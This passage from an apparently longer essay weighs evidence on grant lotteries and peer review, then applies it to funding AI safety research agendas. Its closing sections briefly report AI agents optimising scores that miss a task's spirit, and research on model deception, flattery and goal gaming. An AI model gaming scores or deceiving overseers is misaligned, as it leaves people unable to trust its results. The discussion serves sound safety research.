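New Zealand's ballot began in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, used it as a randomised experiment and followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. In an announcement by HERC, an Oxford research centre, co-author Philip Clarke said the results were inconclusive about whether funding raised later output. The experiment compared researchers who won funding with those who did not, so even a clear result would not have shown whether a lottery picks better or worse projects than ranking does.

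The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science in the UK, has used a lottery for its small grants of about £10,000 since 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) announced that the trial would run until 2028. Applications had risen by about 70%, and around 60% of applicants passed the quality threshold. If the academy could fund a fifth of all applicants, its lottery would match the fourth rule in the table above, which loses more than half of the gain from ranking.

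People of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders, so the change in awards came mostly from a change in who applied. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the partly randomised scheme with two of the academy's fellowship programmes and estimated that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year.

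The draw itself may also have helped. Interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) show that non-white researchers' share of applications rose from 25% to 35% and their share of awards rose from 19% to 34%, which almost closed the gap between the two shares. The academy says it needs more time to learn about research outcomes.

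After Germany's Volkswagen Foundation introduced a partial lottery, women's share of approved proposals rose from one in six to one in four. DORA (2025), a campaign to reform research assessment, reports that the foundation also funded more early-career researchers and received no complaints from applicants.

The most detailed evidence on what a lottery funds comes from the Austrian Science Fund's (FWF) 1000 Ideas programme, which gives €50,000 to €175,000 for unconventional projects. Reviewers do not know who the applicants are, and a draw decides among the proposals an international jury considers fundable. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, found that applicants' past citations mattered less for success under the lottery and signs of novelty mattered more. Citation outcomes varied more than in FWF's ordinary grants. About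 a fifth of grant holders said their original approach had failed, though Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, puts the share at a quarter.

These findings fit the programme's aims, but the lottery may explain them only in part. A random draw can weaken the link between past citations and funding, but it cannot favour novel proposals, so any preference for novelty must come from the jury, the anonymous review or who applies. A wider spread of outcomes is good only if it includes more big successes, since more failures would also widen it. The evaluation reports €47.5 million in follow-on grants, compared with €16.3 million spent. This shows that other funders valued the work, but not that ranking the proposals would have led to worse choices. FWF plans to keep the programme, with the option of a draw, if its 2027–2029 budget allows.

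These trials provide good evidence about who applies and who wins, but none has shown whether a lottery raises or lowers the average impact of funded research, and most are far too small to do so. If proposals' ranking correlates with their later impact at 0.09, drawing 20 grants by lottery from the top 40 proposals lowers average impact by only 0.04 standard deviations compared with funding the top 20. A trial would need about 10,000 grants in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With a correlation of 0.3, about 900 per arm would be enough.

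### The cost of review

When Fang and Casadevall wrote, NIH's review centre had a budget of $110 million, which paid for more than 24,000 scientists to review about 75,000 applications, or roughly $1,500 per application. The centre's budget was less than 0.4% of NIH's total of about $30 billion, so saving money on review is a poor reason to give up even a weak signal. With a correlation of 0.09 and NIH's spread of citations, Fang and Casadevall's lottery would lower average citations by about 6% to 11% compared with strict ranking. The lottery therefore has to be justified by fairness, or by their claim that scores in the pool contain no information.

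Most of the time spent on a grant competition goes into writing proposals. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a German programme for innovative university teaching that holds a lottery before anyone writes a full proposal. In 2024, 6,033 people submitted a statement of up to 1,500 characters. The foundation drew 500 of them, received 461 full proposals and funded 152. A full proposal took the applicant and collaborators about 72 hours, while each review took under two. A lottery held after review, as in Britain and Austria, saves applicants almost none of that time unless they decide to put less work into their proposals.

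Luebber and colleagues estimate that the whole process took time worth €4.2 million, or 8.4% of the €50 million budget, and that conventional review would have taken €13.1 million, or 26.3%. The second figure is hypothetical. It relies on applicants' guesses about whether they would have written a full proposal without the draw, and only about one in six answered the survey. The short statements still took about 11 hours each, and roughly twice as many hours in total as the full proposals.

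Women won about 47% of the grants in the two lottery years, up from 38% before. But the earlier round was first come, first served, so the rise does not show how a lottery compares with ordinary review. Applicants split almost evenly over which system they preferred. They liked the lighter workload, but only a quarter expected the lottery to fund better proposals.

The selection formula allows a rough comparison of the time an early lottery saves with the impact it loses. With the success rate of about 4% that Luebber and colleagues assumed for conventional review, the winners would score 2.15 standard deviations above the average applicant. If a lottery first narrows the pool and reviewers then fund a third of the remaining proposals, the winners would score only 1.10 above the average. If the correlation r is 0.09 and outcomes are as spread out as NIH citations, the lottery loses about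 19% of the average project's impact, which nearly cancels out the time saved, worth about 18% of the budget. If r were 0.3, the loss would be over 60% and would far outweigh the time saved. These numbers are borrowed, since nobody has measured how well reviewers predict the success of teaching projects, but they show how much the case for an early lottery depends on the correlation.

AI may change how much time applicants and reviewers spend on proposals. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, reports that some people attribute high application numbers partly to AI, although tighter budgets also play a part. If a language model cuts the time to write a proposal from 72 hours to 10, an early draw would save applicants much less time than it did in Germany. But reviewers would face more proposals, so a draw would mainly save reviewers' time.

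## What the evidence implies for speculative AI safety agendas

A research agenda is a set of linked projects that share assumptions about what will work. One AI safety agenda tries to detect when a model is lying by reading its internal activity. It assumes that lying leaves a recognisable trace there, and that much more capable models will leave the same trace. Funders must already choose between such agendas, but no published study seems to have tested whether anyone can predict which ones will reduce the risk from AI. Evidence from grants, papers and replications is the best substitute, though only some of it applies to research agendas.

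### How an agenda differs from a project

Studies of grant review treat each grant as a separate case, but projects within an agenda tend to succeed or fail together. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for safety research done by AI. It points out that separate results share assumptions and methods, and that human researchers share biases, so the uncertainties are correlated. An overall conclusion that a system is safe can therefore be wrong even if every individual piece of evidence is right.

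Suppose an agenda's central assumption has a 30% chance of being true, and each of its ten projects has a 50% chance of success if it is true and none if it is false. Each project then has a 15% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.3 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 30%. If the ten projects came from ten unrelated agendas instead, each still with a 15% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%. A panel that scores proposals one by one would miss this difference, because each project has the same chance of success in both cases.

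There are also few past cases to learn from. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the first funders in the field, made more than 820 small grants, mostly to individuals and new organisations, between 2017 and its closure in 2026. They were worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. A trial comparing a lottery with ranking by reviewers would need about 900 grants in each arm, even if reviewers' scores correlated with results at 0.3, and the fund's grants must cover far fewer than 820 separate agendas.

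Some agendas can't show success until much stronger AI exists, which may be too late to improve anyone's choices. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in past forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead. He found it difficult to learn much of value from them, partly because many were too vague to judge.

Citations arrive sooner, but they may measure usefulness to AI companies better than reduced risk. Safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback, which companies then used to turn language models into popular chatbots. The work is very highly cited, and it would be even if it had made AI easier to sell without making it safer. A model trained to predict citations from such papers would give higher scores to agendas with commercial uses.

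### Reviews of past grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) checked the outcomes of 23 of the fund's grants at least two years after they were awarded. The fund had chosen some of them through "independent voting and consensus discussion", according to its report *April 2019* (2019).

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
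| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere gives a success rate of 30% to 40%, but in the table 11 of 23 grants (48%) succeeded, and they received 41% of the money. If all six grants with unknown outcomes also succeeded, the share of grants would be 74%. Some probably did, since he followed up on a few grantees with no visible output and found they had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work.

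The review is weak evidence about whether the fund could predict which grants would succeed. Sempere worked mostly alone from quick internet searches, and he did not look at rejected applicants. He also compared results with what seemed reasonable to expect in hindsight, rather than with forecasts the fund had recorded. Not all the grants were for AI safety research. One kept a community centre in Moscow open, and another paid for Robert Miles's educational videos about AI alignment. Sempere rated the video grant more successful than expected because average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but he noted that its value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change. His most useful observation for a funder is that people who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better, which is consistent with the evidence on past records.

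Coefficient Giving, a much larger funder that was called Open Philanthropy until recently, does record forecasts in advance. Its staff can attach predictions to a grant recommendation, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the 743 that staff had scored as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The score splits into the same three parts as in the replication challenge:

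0.250 (uncertainty) + 0.004 (calibration error) − 0.037 (resolution) = 0.217

The forecasters were well calibrated on the whole, though events they had called more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time (there were just eight such events). They were weaker at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones, with a resolution of 0.037. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 between forecasts and outcomes (√(0.037/0.25)), compared with 0.09 for NIH scores and 0.58 for replication markets.

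That 0.38 is encouraging, but most of the forecasts were about outcomes that are easier to predict than impact, such as whether a grantee would hire staff, whether the funder would want to renew the grant, and whether a trusted expert would think well of the work. The last two are again measures of expert agreement. The person who made a forecast usually also scored it, and another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring. Prieto pools every subject the funder covers, from vaccines to hen welfare, and gives no separate figure for AI. He also says that staff produced most forecasts in seconds or minutes, so more effort might improve them. GiveWell, which funds global health programmes, has begun a similar exercise, and 198 of its 660 forecasts have been resolved.

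The Long-Term Future Fund became harder to check in this way as it grew. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), the fund's departing chair explained that she had stopped requiring detailed grant reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. She named several grants she considered great, including an early one to MATS, the fellowship that later supplied some of the raters for TASTE, but a list of favourites cannot show how often the fund's judgement was right. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, plans quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact.

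### Trusting experts to pick winners

One view is that experienced researchers have enough research taste to recognise the best agendas, so funders should follow their judgement. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* applied this view by offering roughly $40 million for work in areas that staff chose with technical advisers.

The best argument for this view is that experts don't need to be very accurate to be useful. When a few projects produce most of the value, choosing projects by expert scores that have a correlation of only 0.09 with results can raise the average result by 17%. NIH scores were also most informative among the best applications, which are the ones a funder has to choose between. AI safety is a small field, so an expert may know about an applicant's unpublished work and failed attempts, which an NIH review panel seldom does.

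But the gain from weakly predictive ratings is reliable only over many grants. Suppose a funder picks the four highest-rated of 20 agendas, and outcomes are independent and follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.09 between ratings and outcomes, the average outcome of those four would beat that of four drawn at random from a similar set only about 57% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is about 72%. If the agendas shared assumptions, the results would vary even more.

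It is also unclear whose judgement to follow. In TASTE, safety researchers who had not yet discussed the proposals agreed with one another 53% of the time. Some may have excellent taste and others none, but nobody has the outcome data to tell them apart. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* attributes the old fund's record mostly to "particular people's judgement", and the fund closed partly so that a new team would not inherit a reputation it had not earned. If taste belongs to individuals, that decision was sensible, but it also follows that one team's record is of little use in predicting the next team's.

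### Screening out failures and spreading the rest

A funder who doubts that anyone can rank good agendas could reject the clearly bad ones and either spread its money across the rest or choose among them by lottery. Conference reviewers agreed more on which papers to reject than on which were best. If scores correlate with results at only 0.09, funding a random 20 of the top 40 proposals, instead of the top 20, loses almost no expected impact.

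There is also a stronger argument for spreading projects across agendas, which the NIH evidence doesn't contain. In the example above, both sets of ten projects produce 1.5 successes on average, but the set from separate agendas is far more likely to produce at least one. That set is much better if AI safety needs one working method that every developer can copy. If each success adds a separate benefit, the two sets are equally good on average.

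An ordinary lottery would not produce this spread. If 70% of acceptable applications rest on the same assumption, about 70% of the winners will too. The funder would have to group applications by their main assumption and then draw from each group. Deciding which assumptions count as different takes expert judgement.

A lottery also works best when the worst result is a wasted grant, but some AI safety projects could do harm, for instance by making dangerous systems easier to build. Caleb Parikh, who later led the Long-Term Future Fund, commented on the chair's reflections that quite a few grants look marginal to some people but "pretty negative" to others, particularly more experienced managers. The screen would have to catch harmful projects, which are harder to recognise than badly designed experiments. Language models can't yet do this screening, since those that Ho and colleagues tested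 approved 74% of unsound machine-learning proposals on average.

Reviewers who screen out apparent failures may also reject the most original agendas. Reviewers gave highly novel medical proposals lower scores, and it is unclear whether those scores were justified. AI safety has no settled methods, so an agenda may look like a clear failure to most reviewers only because it starts from an assumption they don't share.

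### Backing one informed advocate

Holden Karnofsky defended this kind of bet in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving" for Open Philanthropy. He compares two $1 million grants, one that is certain to prevent 500 deaths and one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he argues that a funder should value them equally and be willing to back work that is more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefit is large enough.

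Karnofsky argues that the best funding opportunities will usually lack strong evidence and expert consensus, because other funders would otherwise have taken them already. Committees tend to compromise on grants that are easy to defend, so he would rather leave the decision to the person who knows the subject best, after that person has sought out the strongest objections. He does not recommend ignoring experts, and considers it a bad sign if none of them agrees. His examples of past successes include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farming research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. He concedes that survivorship bias may affect such examples, since nobody has counted the failed bets.

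The general evidence supports part of this. Citations are so skewed that a group of projects can have the highest average even if most of them fail. NIH grants that staff funded despite bad scores did better than expected from their scores. In Wang's simulation of golden tickets, however, rejected papers with one enthusiastic reviewer later did no better than papers drawn at random. This is good evidence against acting on an arbitrary reviewer's enthusiasm, but weaker evidence against acting on that of a carefully chosen specialist. The reviewers had been assigned a paper and spent limited time on it, whereas Karnofsky's advocate is someone the funder has chosen for deep knowledge of the field.

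Such specialists may be scarce. *Closing the LTFF* says that grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply without many years of experience. The fund therefore relied on people who worked in the field and generally spent three to ten hours a week on grantmaking. From March 2022 to March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263. By default, only one manager looked at an application before the chair gave a second opinion. This resembles Karnofsky's system, but without the months of study he has in mind. A former manager commented that the managers relied heavily on personal networks, which gave applicants they already knew a large advantage. Karnofsky accepts some of this risk because he thinks excluding ideas from trusted friends could mean missing the best ones.

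The argument also depends on small probabilities that are hard to check. If the advocate's 10% is really 1%, the risky grant prevents 50 deaths in expectation, a tenth as many as the safe one. A funder could discover the error from a long enough record. Fifty bets with a true 10% chance would almost always produce at least one hit, while fifty with a 1% chance would produce none about 60% of the time. This only works if the funder can recognise a hit, which is possible for a contraceptive but perhaps not for a disaster that was prevented.

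In the S-Process, which has distributed over $100 million, each evaluator ranks projects, and funders decide which evaluators to follow and in what proportion. The process keeps a lone advocate's ranking instead of averaging it with the others, so a funder could later check which evaluators' favourites had done well.

### Splitting an agenda into claims

Whichever position a funder takes, it can break an agenda into claims and identify those that anyone could check within a year. The table does this for the lie-detection agenda. The figures come from the studies described earlier, and most concern other kinds of research.

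| Claim | Checkable within a year? | Predictor | Its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published lie-detection result holds up on new data | Yes | Prediction market, or the strength of the original evidence | 73% and 72% right in social science |
| The detector beats a simpler method on a current model | Yes | Language model trained on past comparisons | 64% right on unpublished ideas, which could be chance |
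| The team will deliver a working tool | Yes | The funder's forecast and the team's past record | Brier score of 0.217 for forecasts on all subjects |
| Other researchers will take it up | Partly | Citation model, then early citations | Correlation of 0.58 across all fields, but this measures attention |
| Much more capable models will leave the same trace when they lie | No | Expert opinion | Unknown |
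| Using the detector will prevent a catastrophe | No | Expert opinion | Unknown |

For the second claim, a funder could use a forecasting system like the one Wen and colleagues built. But if the experiment takes only a few days, the funder would do better to pay for it than to forecast its result.

Suppose a full agenda costs $1 million, including $100,000 to test its checkable claims, and those claims have a 30% chance of all being true. A funder that tests first and continues only if all the claims hold will spend an average of $100,000 + 0.3 × $900,000 = $370,000 per agenda, so the same budget covers nearly three times as many agendas as it would if each were funded in full.

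The test does much less to settle disagreement about the agenda's ultimate value. If one expert gives the uncheckable claims a 20% chance and another gives them 2%, their overall estimates before the test are 6% and 0.6%. After a successful test, the estimates rise to 20% and 2%, still a factor of ten apart. None of the predictors in this literature would show which expert to believe.

A failed test can also mislead, because a method designed for very capable models may not work on today's. The agenda's supporters should therefore state beforehand whether a failure on current models would change their minds. If it would not, checking the claim first does not really test the agenda and saves the funder nothing.

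### Safety problems with a score

For some safety problems, AI agents can now test ideas so quickly that predicting which ones will work matters little. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier work, proposed a method, trained a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again.

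The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closes. It is a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so uneven progress lowers it. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks scores (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05)^(1/3) = 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

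An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for gaming a goal) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers, who had all published on at least one of the failures, spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For three of the seven, every human idea scored zero. This is some evidence that experts find it hard to identify a winning method in advance, even for a problem they know well. The comparison is unfair because the researchers had one attempt and the agents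 had about 150 per failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck.

A second comparison is more directly about taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. A good starting point matters little when a search can test 150 methods. Requiring the agents to propose more novel methods had mixed effects. In open-ended behavioural tests, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on flattery.

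These results apply to the part of an agenda that can be checked. The benchmarks are proxies for how a model will behave in use, and methods that agents optimised on a single benchmark did not generalise. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and they warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Some serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which makes each test slow and expensive. For such failures, Chen and colleagues propose training models to forecast which experiments are worth running. Forecasts would be most valuable when tests are this slow and expensive, but the forecasting model would have few past results to learn from.

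When researchers can't yet test a claim directly, they can sometimes test a stand-in for it. For example, nobody can yet test whether people will be able to supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves, but researchers can test whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, AI agents working on this task closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000.

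People still have to judge how much such a score reveals about the original question. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three cases at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that the scores agents optimise often miss the spirit of the task, and that researchers who read the agents' long logs often form wrong impressions. Bowkis and colleagues warn that such evidence could convince developers that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if the agents producing it are not trying to deceive anyone. A funder that backs only agendas with a good score would be especially exposed to this mistake, because all of its projects could rely on the same faulty proxy.
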